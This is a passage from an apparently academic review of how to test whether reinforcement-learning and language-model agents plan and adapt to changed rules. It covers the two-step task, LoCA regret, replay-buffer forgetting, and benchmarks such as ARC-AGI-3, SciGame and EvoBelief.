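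Planning may not help much if the barriers move too often. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that had to find food each day in a grid whose barriers partly changed overnight. The agents could see only adjacent squares. In some cases, those that built a map from memory and planned with it needed a twentieth as many steps, or fewer, as agents that mixed random moves with moves towards the food. The advantage grew with the size and difficulty of the grid, as long as the barriers didn't change too much and the agent kept track of its position. Agents also needed a way to search when they had no usable plan. A tester who changes most of a maze at once may therefore see both planners and much simpler agents wander.

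### Habits that pass for planning in the two-step task

Many studies of planning in people use the two-step task, in which the transition probabilities never change. A person first chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state $a$ and B to state $b$, but on 30% of trials the destinations are reversed. The person then makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift over time.

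Trials with a rare transition help distinguish planning from simple habit. Suppose someone chooses A, makes a rare transition to $b$ and gets a reward. Someone acting from simple habit becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A planner infers that $b$ is now a good place and switches to B, which usually leads there. Researchers therefore take switching after a rare, rewarded transition as a sign of planning.

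*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a habit that does the same thing. It uses the last outcome as a cue, with one stored response for each cue. The response is A after a reward in $a$ or no reward in $b$, and B after no reward in $a$ or a reward in $b$. The table shows what each strategy favours after the person has chosen A.

| What happened after A | Simple habit | Planner | Habit with outcome as cue |
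|---|---|---|---|
| State $a$, reward | A | A | A |
| State $a$, no reward | B | B | B |
| State $b$, reward | A | B | B |
| State $b$, no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. A model-free agent can learn the four responses by trial and error, without storing where A and B lead, and the usual analysis would classify it as a planner. Another strategy in the same paper estimates which of the two states is currently better and takes a fixed action for each answer. Its choices also look much like a planner's.

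In the original task, an agent has little reason to learn such a list. The planner that Akam and colleagues simulated earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and the simple habit on 55.8%, while choosing at random earned one on 50%. They also studied a simpler version, which would suit animals better because good choices earn more rewards. In that version, each action leads to its usual state 80% of the time, and one state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until their reward rates swap. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials in this version and the simple habit on 59.4%.

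The four-entry list does better than the simple habit. While $a$ is the better state, the list picks A with probability 0.8 wherever the last trial ended, because a visit to $a$ usually brings a reward and a visit to $b$ usually doesn't. Choosing A pays off with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and choosing B with probability 0.32. Apart from the first trial after the states trade places, the list therefore earns

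$$0.8 \times 0.68 + 0.2 \times 0.32 = 0.608.$$

After thousands of trials, an animal has an incentive to learn these responses and enough experience to learn them. People who have just had the task explained to them are less likely to be using such a list, and Akam and colleagues accept that the evidence of planning is strong in that case.

Even the simple habit can look like planning in the simplified version. An agent that already favours the better action will probably repeat it whatever happens next, and that action more often leads to a reward after a usual transition or no reward after a rare one. The agent therefore repeats its choice often after these trials, as a planner would. The analysis can correct for this by including whether the last choice was the better one, but this correction doesn't distinguish the four-entry list from planning.

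Changing the transitions would distinguish a planner from an agent using the list. If the experimenter made A usually lead to $b$ and B to $a$, the agent using the list would keep choosing the wrong action 80% of the time and earn a reward on only 39.2% of trials, worse than choosing at random. A planner would recover as soon as it had learned the new destinations, while the other agent would have to relearn its responses through trial and error. The ordinary two-step task can't distinguish a planner from an agent using the successor representation either, because it changes only the rewards.

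### Successes that are hard to explain without planning

Each of these alternatives depends on something a tester can remove. Stored responses need practice under the test conditions. The successor representation needs either stable transitions or new experience that runs from the starting point through the change. Replay needs time between when the agent learns of the change and when it has to choose.

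Suppose the building has six starting rooms, six middle rooms and six end rooms with different rewards. Each starting room always leads to the same middle room, but the tester can pair the middle rooms with the end rooms in 720 ways and arrange the rewards in 720 ways, which gives 518,400 combinations. The agent practises on some of them. The tester then announces a combination the agent has never seen and immediately asks it to choose one starting room.

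An agent that reliably picks the best start on its first attempt can't be using a separate response for each combination. Its old table of visits would send it to the wrong ends, and it has had no chance to replay moves under the new arrangement. When it chooses, it must therefore use the announced links to work out where the starts lead, whether it reasons forward from the starts or backward from the largest reward. This would count as planning even if the agent had learned the procedure through model-free training, which is how the recurrent policy in the reversed corridor learned its simpler strategy.

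Timing can also help show whether there was planning. Looking up a stored prediction takes about as long for a distant reward as for a near one, but working through the links should take longer for longer paths. The Sokoban network fit the second pattern, since it needed more idle steps to avoid the trap in longer corridors. In the picture experiment, people answered more slowly after transition changes, which is a weaker hint that they were planning.

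None of the experiments with people or rats combined a changed transition, an unpractised solution and a choice with no time to rehearse. The castle experiment came close, because people had to choose from a room they hadn't revisited since the change. But they had already seen the new transitions in nine practice runs, with time between runs for replay. If the experimenters had announced the change at the moment of choice, a correct first move would have been much stronger evidence of planning.

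## Tests that change one part of an environment and score behaviour in another

In the castle experiment, people learned about a change in the later rooms and then made a choice in the first room, which they hadn't revisited. Van Seijen and colleagues built a test for artificial agents on the same principle, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The agent learns a whole environment, then one small part of it changes, and the agent gets new experience only in that part. The tester scores its choices elsewhere. To choose well, the agent has to combine the new experience with what it learned before the change.

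### Two ends and a one-way passage

The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the episode. In task A, T1 is worth 4 points and T2 is worth 2. In task B, T1 is worth 1 point and everything else stays the same. A one-way passage leads to the area around T1, so an agent that enters this area can't leave before the episode ends.

1. The agent trains on task A, with starting points across the environment, until it has nothing more to learn.
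2. The task switches to B. The agent now starts every episode beyond the one-way passage, so it can discover that T1 has lost value but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains on task B with access to the whole environment. At regular intervals, the tester pauses the training, starts the agent roughly halfway between the two ends, and records how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

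Suppose the halfway point is 12 moves from each end and the discount factor is 0.97. From there, going to T1 in task A is worth $4 \times 0.97^{11} = 2.86$ and going to T2 is worth 1.43. In task B, going to T1 is worth only 0.72, so the agent should go to T2 instead. The best choice switches from T1 to T2 almost everywhere, because in both tasks the end with the larger reward is better unless it is at least 23 moves farther away than the other. An agent that stores only values will lower those near T1 during phase 2, but its value for heading to T1 from the halfway point will still be 2.86.

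Let $f_i$ be the fraction of runs that reach T2 in the $i$-th evaluation, and $\Delta$ the number of training steps between evaluations. Then

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta.$$

This regret is measured in training steps rather than lost reward. An agent that failed every run for 5,000 steps and then passed every run would have a regret of 5,000. A regret of zero means the agent passed from the first evaluation, before phase 3 had given it any new experience. It must then have used what it had learned about T1 to change its choices in places it hadn't visited since the change, which it could only have done through its own computation.

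### Learning slowly and adapting at once

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on a 25 × 4 grid. Some of their agents learned a table of transitions and rewards. The strongest planner among these used value iteration, which recalculates the value of every state from the model until the values are consistent. Sarsa and Q-learning are model-free methods that store a value for each action in each state. The middle column shows the regret of agents that skipped the first two phases and started with task B.

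| Agent | Regret without phases 1 and 2 | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, full value iteration | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with a learning rate one tenth as high | 78,790 | 0 |
| Learned model, one value updated per step | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Sarsa | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |

The agent in the second row learns the task from scratch more slowly than Q-learning does, but adapts to the local change immediately. So the test separates flexibility from speed of learning. The agent in the third row has the same kind of model as the first, but it plans so little that information about the change takes time to spread.

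LoCA regret also depends on the kind of model. Van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict the agent's state one, two or five steps ahead. Predicting farther ahead reduced the regret of an agent learning from scratch from 42,980 to 34,510, but raised the LoCA regret from 1,680 to 34,770. A five-step prediction depends on what the agent usually does during those steps, and by the end of phase 1 the agent was usually walking to T1. A successor representation depends on past behaviour in the same way, so it should also adapt poorly in this test, even though only a reward has changed.

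MuZero was then tested on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, with the car almost at a standstill. MuZero's LoCA regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120 depending on its settings, while Sarsa's was 7,300. Letting MuZero simulate twice as many futures before each move made little difference. MuZero searched before every move but still needed retraining after one reward changed.

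*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) suggests part of the reason. MuZero's model can become less accurate the more a policy differs from the ones that gathered its data. After the change in Mountain Car, the agent had to evaluate driving to the bottom of the hill, which it had mostly stopped doing.

### From a score to a pass or fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) that a LoCA regret above zero is weak evidence of whether an agent's learning is model-based. In phase 3 the agent can revisit the whole environment, so it can recover with or without a model. How fast it recovers also depends on how it explores and represents states. MuZero's lead over Sarsa could therefore come from faster relearning. The score also varies with the time limit and the exact starting points, and in a stochastic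 environment even a perfect agent sometimes ends up in the wrong place.

They replaced the score with a simpler verdict. The tester measures the agent's average return throughout training, from starting points all over the environment, and compares it with the best possible return. An agent passes if it comes close to the best in both phase 1 and phase 2. If it does so only in phase 1, it fails, and if it never masters phase 1, the test gives no verdict. (PlaNet, a planner that van Seijen and colleagues also tried on Mountain Car, belongs in the last group because it couldn't solve the original task.)

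Wan and colleagues showed that small details of planning can determine whether an agent adapts. They compared three agents with learned tables on a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three did about equally well in phase 1, but only one passed phase 2. That agent used its model to update the value of a randomly chosen state at every step. Another had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the state it was in. It was always near T1 in phase 2, so its values elsewhere never changed. The third had a two-step model that still reflected its old behaviour.

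Both failing model-based agents scored lower in phase 2 than Sarsa, which is model-free. Sarsa kept walking to T1 and collecting its 1 point, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A tester who compared only scores might have ranked Sarsa above the two model-based agents.

### Outdated memories and lost ones

Wan and colleagues also tested two agents that learn world models from images. PlaNet tries out action sequences in its model before it acts. DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience generated by its model, then acts from that policy. The task was to move a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners, and both agents failed phase 2.

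The cause was the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which such agents train their models. After the change, the buffer still holds many memories of T1 paying 4 points. If a fraction $p$ of the T1 memories in the training data are outdated, a model that fits the average will predict

$$4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p.$$

This stays above T2's 2 points until $p$ falls below one third. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 at the end of phase 2. Given that prediction, T1 is still the right choice from most starting points.

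Emptying the buffer when the task changed didn't help. DreamerV2 then predicted T1's new reward correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training it on one area can overwrite what it learned about others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A large buffer protects against this by keeping old data, but it also keeps data that is no longer correct.

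Wan and colleagues avoided this dilemma by modifying linear Dyna, a mathematically simpler planner. It describes each state by a few active features out of many, so learning about T1 barely affects its predictions elsewhere. The original linear Dyna failed because it practised on feature patterns that matched no real state. The modified version practised on states it had visited, and it passed on Mountain Car even when half of the car's actions were random. A neural-network version of the modified agent failed.

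Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues fixed the neural versions by changing which memories the buffer discards. When full, an ordinary buffer drops its oldest memory, whereas theirs drops the oldest memory near the new one. To judge nearness, they trained a network to give similar codes to states one action apart. New visits to T1 then replace old memories of T1 but not those of T2. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural Dyna agent all passed. On Mountain Car, the Dyna agent needed only about 30,000 memories, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

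The result can depend on when the test ends. On an 8 × 8 grid, Dyna agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best possible return partway through phase 2 and would have passed if the test had ended then, but they later got worse. For a while, the buffer held more new samples of T1 than old ones and still held samples from everywhere else.

The agents in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) adapt faster still, because they use separate reward predictors for different regions and retrain only the one that has become inaccurate. The failures reported in 2022 therefore came from how the agents stored and used their data, rather than from a fixed limit of neural world models.

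Passing doesn't show that an agent plans when it chooses an action, however, because Dyna agents can also pass. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues write that adapting in this way is impossible without an internal world model, but a model-free learner that replays memories from their buffer should also be able to adapt. Alver and colleagues call the buffer itself a "non-parametric model". If we accept that label, the claim holds, but "model" then includes a plain record of past moves.

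### DreamerV3 and the same two problems

Outdated memories still hamper newer agents. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to make a simulated body walk, then doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength. The table gives the average return between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after each change.

| Change | Whole buffer kept | Buffer cut to the latest 10,000 memories |
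|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | 173 | 467 |

When Yang increased gravity by only 50%, the result reversed. Much of the old experience was still useful, so the agent that kept its memories recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded them levelled off at about 716.

These law changes affected the whole environment, and the agent kept training in all of it. Unlike in a LoCA test, it therefore couldn't be hurt by forgetting unvisited places. The same is true of a world-model agent that drove a real car in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026). It took about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in the car's dynamics. This measures how quickly the agent relearned, but doesn't show whether it could use a change observed in one place to adjust its behaviour elsewhere.

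In Nijjer (2026), *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, an agent's policy got worse at an earlier task even though its world model retained the information the agent needed. Nijjer trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence, with a buffer that never discarded anything. By the end, the agent's scores on the second task had dropped to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs, but its model still distinguished rewarding from unrewarding steps in that task as well as it had when the task was new.

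Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the policy, using imagined experience and no new contact with the environment. DreamerV3's usual training method failed to restore the skill in any of the three runs. Having the policy imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts restored it in all three, with scores of 0.85 to 0.92. The model evidently held enough information to solve the task, even while the agent was failing at it. (The study used a small network, and its tasks followed one another without any change to the rules within a task.)

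### Why a model-based agent can fail

Every agent in the next table has an explicit learned model, so the label "model-based" doesn't predict which of them will adapt.

| Agent | Its model after the change | How the model affects its choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, full value iteration | corrected near T1, accurate elsewhere | recalculates all values | passes |
| Table, updates only the current state | corrected near T1, accurate elsewhere | leaves distant values unchanged | fails |
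| PlaNet, ordinary buffer | outdated near T1 or forgotten elsewhere | searches through it before acting | fails |
| PlaNet, local forgetting | corrected near T1, accurate elsewhere | searches through it before acting | passes |

The two table agents both have a good model but use it differently. The two versions of PlaNet plan in the same way, but only one can update its model without damaging it. In practice, then, an agent can have a model but be unable to update it or unable to plan with it, and it will fail if it lacks either ability.

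Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, similarly conclude from the LoCA results that an agent that learns a model and searches with it may still be unable to revise what has changed and keep what remains true. A low return also doesn't show which part of the agent failed. Wan and colleagues found the cause of DreamerV2's failure by mapping the rewards its model predicted across the whole environment.

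### Blocking a passage instead of changing a reward

The LoCA test allows the transitions near T1 to change as well as the reward, but van Seijen, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and their colleagues changed only the reward in their experiments. Meinert and colleagues call the test narrow for this reason.

Alver and colleagues did include a version with altered transitions. In phase 2, the area around T1 became slippery, with a slip probability of 0.2, and T1's reward dropped at the same time. The agents performed in much the same way as before, but the slipperiness probably had little to do with it. If a slip merely wastes a move and the discount factor is 0.97, each slippery square multiplies the value of reaching T1 by

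$$\frac{0.8}{1 - 0.97 \times 0.2} \approx 0.993.$$

It would take 93 such squares to halve T1's value, so the best choice from the halfway point would have stayed the same without the drop in reward. One of the agents that adapted also froze its whole model in phase 2 except for a single reward predictor, so it can't have learned that the floor was slippery.

The local-forgetting buffer has a similar limitation in PlaNet and DreamerV2. When a memory becomes outdated, the agent stops learning from the memory's reward but can still use the recorded movement to train its transition predictions. If a wall closed a gap, the model could keep learning from old trips through it. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues add that their measure of nearness would need updating if the transitions changed, because a new wall can make the path between neighbouring squares long.

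In *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, Sun (2026) changes only the transitions in a simulated circular maze where gates can close. An agent with a frozen map kept heading for a closed gate, while one that corrected its map found another route once the gate came into view. A third agent had learned from earlier episodes that the state of one gate helps predict the state of the next. In 15 episodes where a closure made the old route useless, this agent abandoned its old target almost instantly, while the agent that had to see the gate took 7.8 seconds on average. In 15 others, the change didn't affect the best route, and these two agents finished in exactly the same time.

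Sun built the planner and the structure of the map into these agents, so the results don't show what a trained network would do. The agents could also move freely after the change, unlike agents in a LoCA test. But the comparison between changes that matter and changes that don't is worth copying.

A LoCA test of transitions could use the 25 × 4 grid. T1 fills the first column and is always worth 4 points, and T2 fills the last column and is always worth 2. The one-way passage lies between columns 5 and 4.

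1. The agent trains on the whole grid. From column 13, it should learn to go left, which is worth 2.86.
2. The tester puts an invisible wall between columns 2 and 1, starts the agent in columns 2 to 4, and ends each episode after 20 moves. The agent can learn that it no longer reaches T1, but it gets no new experience of the rest of the grid.
3. The tester stops all learning and starts the agent in column 13. Going left now leads into a dead end and earns nothing, while going right earns 1.43.

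The wall has to be invisible because an agent that could see it from column 13 wouldn't need to remember anything from phase 2. An agent with only stored values will have lowered its values for columns 2 to 4, but its value for column 5 will still be 3.65, so it will go left.

An agent might also go right for the wrong reason. It never reaches T1 in phase 2, so if it uses a neural network, it might forget that T1 is worth 4 points. The tester can check this by reading the model's reward prediction for T1. In a separate set of runs, the wall should block only three of the four rows. T1 is then at most three moves farther away and still worth at least 2.61 from column 13, so the agent should go left. If it goes right, it has learned to avoid the area without working out whether it can still reach T1.

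A useful companion test would be a law change that swaps the left and right buttons only in columns 2 to 4. T1 would still be the better end, so a good agent should walk left as usual and switch buttons when it reaches those columns. The corridor agent with a single control setting would apply the swap to the whole grid and set off in the wrong direction.

To find out when the agent plans, the tester can run phase 3 twice from the same saved copy of the agent, once after letting it practise on remembered or imagined experience and once after correcting its model without any practice. A Dyna agent should pass only the first run, while an agent that searches far enough ahead should pass both.

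## Language-model agents under changed rules

A tester who swaps the buttons in the corridor can tell a language model about the change in one sentence. A language model is a network trained to predict text, and it becomes an agent when a program repeatedly shows it the situation and carries out the action it writes. It can adapt while its weights stay frozen because the record of the episode so far, called the context, serves as its memory. It often writes out its reasoning, which may include a plan, before it acts. It also has expectations from its training text, such as that walls block movement and poison is harmful. These expectations can bias it toward the old rule even if the tester never trained it on that rule.

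An agent that plans can cope with an unannounced rule change only if it notices the change, revises its world model and plans with the revised model. Most tests of language models measure only one or two of these abilities.

### Telling the agent what has changed

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how much it helps to tell agents about a rule change. Their agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal, such as processing files. The researchers took a working solution and changed something it depended on, but kept the goal and scoring the same. For instance, they might make the folder that the solution writes to read-only. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a new one succeeded.

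Across seven models, the average success rate on one set of tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The researchers then described the change in the instructions, without advice on what to do about it. If $P_{\text{base}}$, $P_{\text{novel}}$ and $P_{\text{disc}}$ are the success rates on the original task, the changed task and the changed task with the description, the share of the loss that the description recovers is

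$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}.$$

A model that falls from 80% to 50% when the rules change, then reaches 71% when told about the change, has recovered 70% of its loss. Models in the study recovered 71.7% of their loss on average, and every model recovered more than half. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, so the remaining loss isn't necessarily due to bad planning.

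The researchers also labelled how far the agent got in each run where the rule change was not disclosed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 detected the change equally often but responded to it very differently.

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| worked out what had changed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
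| completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Grok-4.20's largest drop between the labelled stages is from noticing to diagnosing, roughly where an agent would revise its world model. GPT-5.5 generated the tasks, and a judge based on it assigned the labels, so the comparison may slightly favor GPT-5.5. The last two rows don't establish planning, because training text contains many fixes for read-only folders and a model could reproduce one without planning.

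### Exploring first, then answering questions

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, wanted to test what an agent had learned about an environment without giving it a reward to chase. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of strategy games. The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks, which makes 129 problems in all:

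- In the prediction task, it watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing content of the last frame from six options.
- In the planning task, it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.
- In the change-detection task, one rule changes while it is acting, and it has to report the first step at which this happened.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People did better than the models on all three kinds of task, and scored 0.935 overall, according to PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding*. The models, like the people, could learn during the test, unlike in the Atari comparison.

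The human score, however, is the 80th percentile of twenty people's scores on each problem, which the researchers chose because many online participants made little effort. If only five of the twenty solve a problem, its human score is 1. Each model had a single attempt, so the gap is between one run of a model and a fairly good participant. The average participant would have scored lower.

In the models' written reasoning, Warrier and colleagues found that the models often kept the rules they had inferred while exploring, even after recognising that new observations contradicted them. This happened especially in the prediction task. As described, that task involves no rule change, so the contradictions presumably arose because the models had inferred some rules incorrectly.

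The models had also explored less systematically than people. Resets and waiting made up about a quarter of people's actions, split roughly evenly, but less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to check what caused an effect.

AutumnBench doesn't test whether an agent can plan with a revised world model. In the change-detection task, the agent only has to identify when the rule changed, and the planning task takes place in the world the agent has already explored. An agent could do well on both and still be unable to act on a change it had detected.

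### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Newer models do far better on a comparable test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in late March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that models sometimes understood an action's immediate effect but built a wrong model of the game around it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training.

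Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. The November entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard include GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

These models also learn the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level. An agent that found solutions by trying everything would have needed many more actions.

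Astra's score depended heavily on what it could remember. At one setting for reasoning effort, it scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% on the same type of game when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A tester who had seen only the lower score could easily have attributed it to a poor grasp of the rules.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn a model of an environment from scratch and use it to reach a goal. It isn't designed to test whether the agent can revise that model, because the tester doesn't teach the agent one set of rules and then replace those rules.

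### Altered laws of nature

Language models already know many laws of physics, so a tester can change one of those laws to study how a model revises what it knows. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) has a model investigate a simulated system and submit a formula for how the system behaves. Each system comes in an original version and an altered one, with the same inputs and measurements. The alteration might change an exponent or add an interaction between two inputs. Twenty of the laws are historical, and another 24 come from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs.

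The table gives results for GPT-6 Astra when it had to find the law without being given any candidates. The first figure in each cell is the share of runs in which its formula predicted new measurements within the permitted error. The second is the share in which the formula was also exactly right.

| Laws | Evidence | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | none | 56.7% / 36.7% | 0% / 0% |
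| Historical | four preset observations | 100% / 66.7% | 20.0% / 0% |
| Historical | its own experiments | 100% / 63.3% | 95.0% / 1.7% |
| Recent | none | 23.6% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Recent | four preset observations | 90.3% / 20.8% | 41.7% / 9.7% |
| Recent | its own experiments | 100% / 19.4% | 98.6% / 16.7% |

A world model only has to predict consequences, and by that standard Astra learned the altered laws almost as reliably as the originals when it could choose its own experiments. Zhao and colleagues instead emphasise how rarely models recover the exact formula, and they conclude that familiar knowledge hinders models once the law is different. They also note that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physical explanation, so Astra's formulas may still fail outside the range of inputs tested.

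The length of the test also mattered. On the recent altered laws, Astra had succeeded in only 30.6% of runs after eight experiments, compared with 98.6% by the end. A short test would have made a capable learner look like one that keeps applying the old rules.

The low scores with four observations are ambiguous too. Prior knowledge may have misled the model about the altered laws, or it may have helped with the originals by filling in what four observations don't determine. The results on the recent laws somewhat support the second explanation, because Astra couldn't have memorised the originals but did much better on them than on the altered versions. Perhaps the altered laws are more complicated, or fit less well with what a physicist would expect.

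A second version of the test makes the two cases almost equally difficult. The model receives both formulas, the original $g$ and the altered $g'$, combined as

$$G(x; s) = (1-s)\,g(x) + s\,g'(x),$$

and has to find out whether the hidden $s$ is 0 or 1. Suppose a force falls with the square of distance in the original law and with the cube in the altered one. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force if $s = 0$ and an eighth if $s = 1$, so a well-chosen comparison settles the matter.

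Given four preset observations of the historical systems, Astra, the strongest model, made predictions within the permitted error in every run, under both the original and altered laws. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 95.0% of runs with the original laws but only 45.0% with the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash in 96.7% and 58.3%. The model doesn't need to invent a formula here, so the drop is much better evidence that familiar laws interfere with weaker models' predictions. SciGame measures how well a model revises its predictions, but it doesn't require the model to use the new law to reach a goal.

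### When the words point to the old rule

A tester can also make the names of things misleading. For *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used coding agents to help generate 36 text environments. Eight of them invert the usual meanings, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Surprisingly, seven models scored higher in the inverted environments, averaging 40.69% of the available reward, compared with 34.86% in the ordinary ones.

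Zhang and colleagues checked whether the inverted environments were just easier. They took ordinary environments, kept the rules and inverted only the wording, and performance dropped by 68.8%. Misleading wording therefore makes a task harder, and scores on the inverted set were probably higher because the generator had built simpler levels for it. The second comparison is more reliable because only it holds the rules constant. It measures the combined effect of the wording on learning the rules and acting on them, since failure at either could lower the reward.

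The puzzle game Baba Is You turns rules into objects. Blocks of text on the board form sentences such as WALL IS STOP, and if the player pushes the blocks into a different sentence, the game obeys the new one. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, used it to compare what a model expects of a word with what the current rules state. They measured

$$\Delta P = P(\text{move that fits the stated rule}) - P(\text{move that fits the usual meaning}).$$

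For Llama-3-70B, an older open model, $\Delta P$ was −0.18 when the prompt described the situation in ordinary language, so the model favoured the usual meaning. Llama-3-8B favoured it less strongly. When the prompt expressed the rules as code, $\Delta P$ for the 70B model rose to +0.29, so the same model could follow an unusual rule if the format didn't trigger associations with ordinary walls.

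### Writing the rules as code and searching over them

Xu and colleagues built an agent based on this result. A language model with 7 billion parameters reads the board and writes a Python program that returns the next state for any state and action. A conventional search algorithm then uses that program to search for a winning sequence of moves. If the rules on the board change, the model writes a new program.

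To stop the model from relying on the usual meanings, the researchers trained it on about 600 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair show the same map, but one has WALL IS STOP and the other has WALL IS PASS. The correct programs differ, so the model can get both right only by reading the rule.

They tested it on levels whose rules fit the words, levels whose rules contradict them and levels whose rules have to change during play.

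| Player | Rules fit the words | Rules contradict the words | Rules change during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves directly | 62.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to solve the level | 71.1% | 31.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, writing and debugging the rules as code, with search | 62.2% | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Xu and colleagues' model with search, ordinary training | 88.9% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
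| Xu and colleagues' model with search, paired training | 93.3% | 75.6% | 62.0% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |

The last model beats Gemini 3 Pro by far, but it had trained on this kind of level and Gemini hadn't. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than Gemini, makes a fairer comparison. It did no better than Gemini on ordinary levels, but it lost only 9 points when the rules contradicted the words, while Gemini lost 49 when it chose moves directly. Separating the rules from the choice of moves seems to reduce the influence of the words' familiar meanings. People lost 13 points too, so some of the decline may reflect harder levels.

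Paired training added 4 points on the ordinary levels, 16 on the contradictory ones and 14 on the changing ones. The search was the same, so the gain came from programs that modeled the rules better.

These levels barely test whether an agent notices a rule change, because the rules are in plain view and the player often changes them deliberately. They do test whether the agent can revise its model of the rules and plan with it. An experimenter can attribute a failure to the model if the program predicts the wrong next state, or to the search if the program is right and the agent still loses.

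### A silent change with no one to announce it

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering noticing, revising and planning in one test. The language model's weights stay frozen, and an external store holds rules of the form "if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, then $Y$ follows". A rule can influence the agent's choices only after enough separate observations support it. Counterexamples narrow the rule, and repeated ones can remove it from use.

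In one experiment, the agent has to open a locked door and lift a box in the room behind it. The door is red, but the red key doesn't open it, though most people and models would assume it does. The blue key works for 20 episodes, and then, without warning, only the green one does. One version also requires the door to be shut and the agent's hands to be empty before it can lift the box.

In that version, the agent succeeded in 61.7% of episodes before the switch and 95.0% after it. A control agent with the same language model but no learned rules never succeeded. In an easier version, the control succeeded about half the time both before and after the switch, while the full system's success rate fell from 83.3% to 78.3%. According to the records, when the key failed after the switch, the agent dropped its old rule, experimented again, and learned a new one.

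The rules also affected what the agent did. When the researchers let it run the same experiments but blocked it from acting on plans based on the rules, success fell, especially in the version that needs a long chain of steps. Swapping all the names of colours and rooms didn't hurt performance, so the rules didn't depend on what the words usually mean. However, the designers built the cycle of testing and discarding rules into the system, and a language model keeping its own notes might not follow that cycle. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a prompt turned incomplete evidence into a definitive rule, and suggests linking each rule to the observations behind it, as EvoBelief does.

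### Does a written model count as an internal one?

In the last two systems, the predictions come from a Python program or a list of rules outside the network. One can reasonably say that such an agent has an internal world model if "the agent" means the whole system. PlaNet, which clearly has a world model, also keeps its model and search in separate components. The program that Xu and colleagues' agent writes predicts the next state for every action, and the agent must use it because the search has no other source of predictions.

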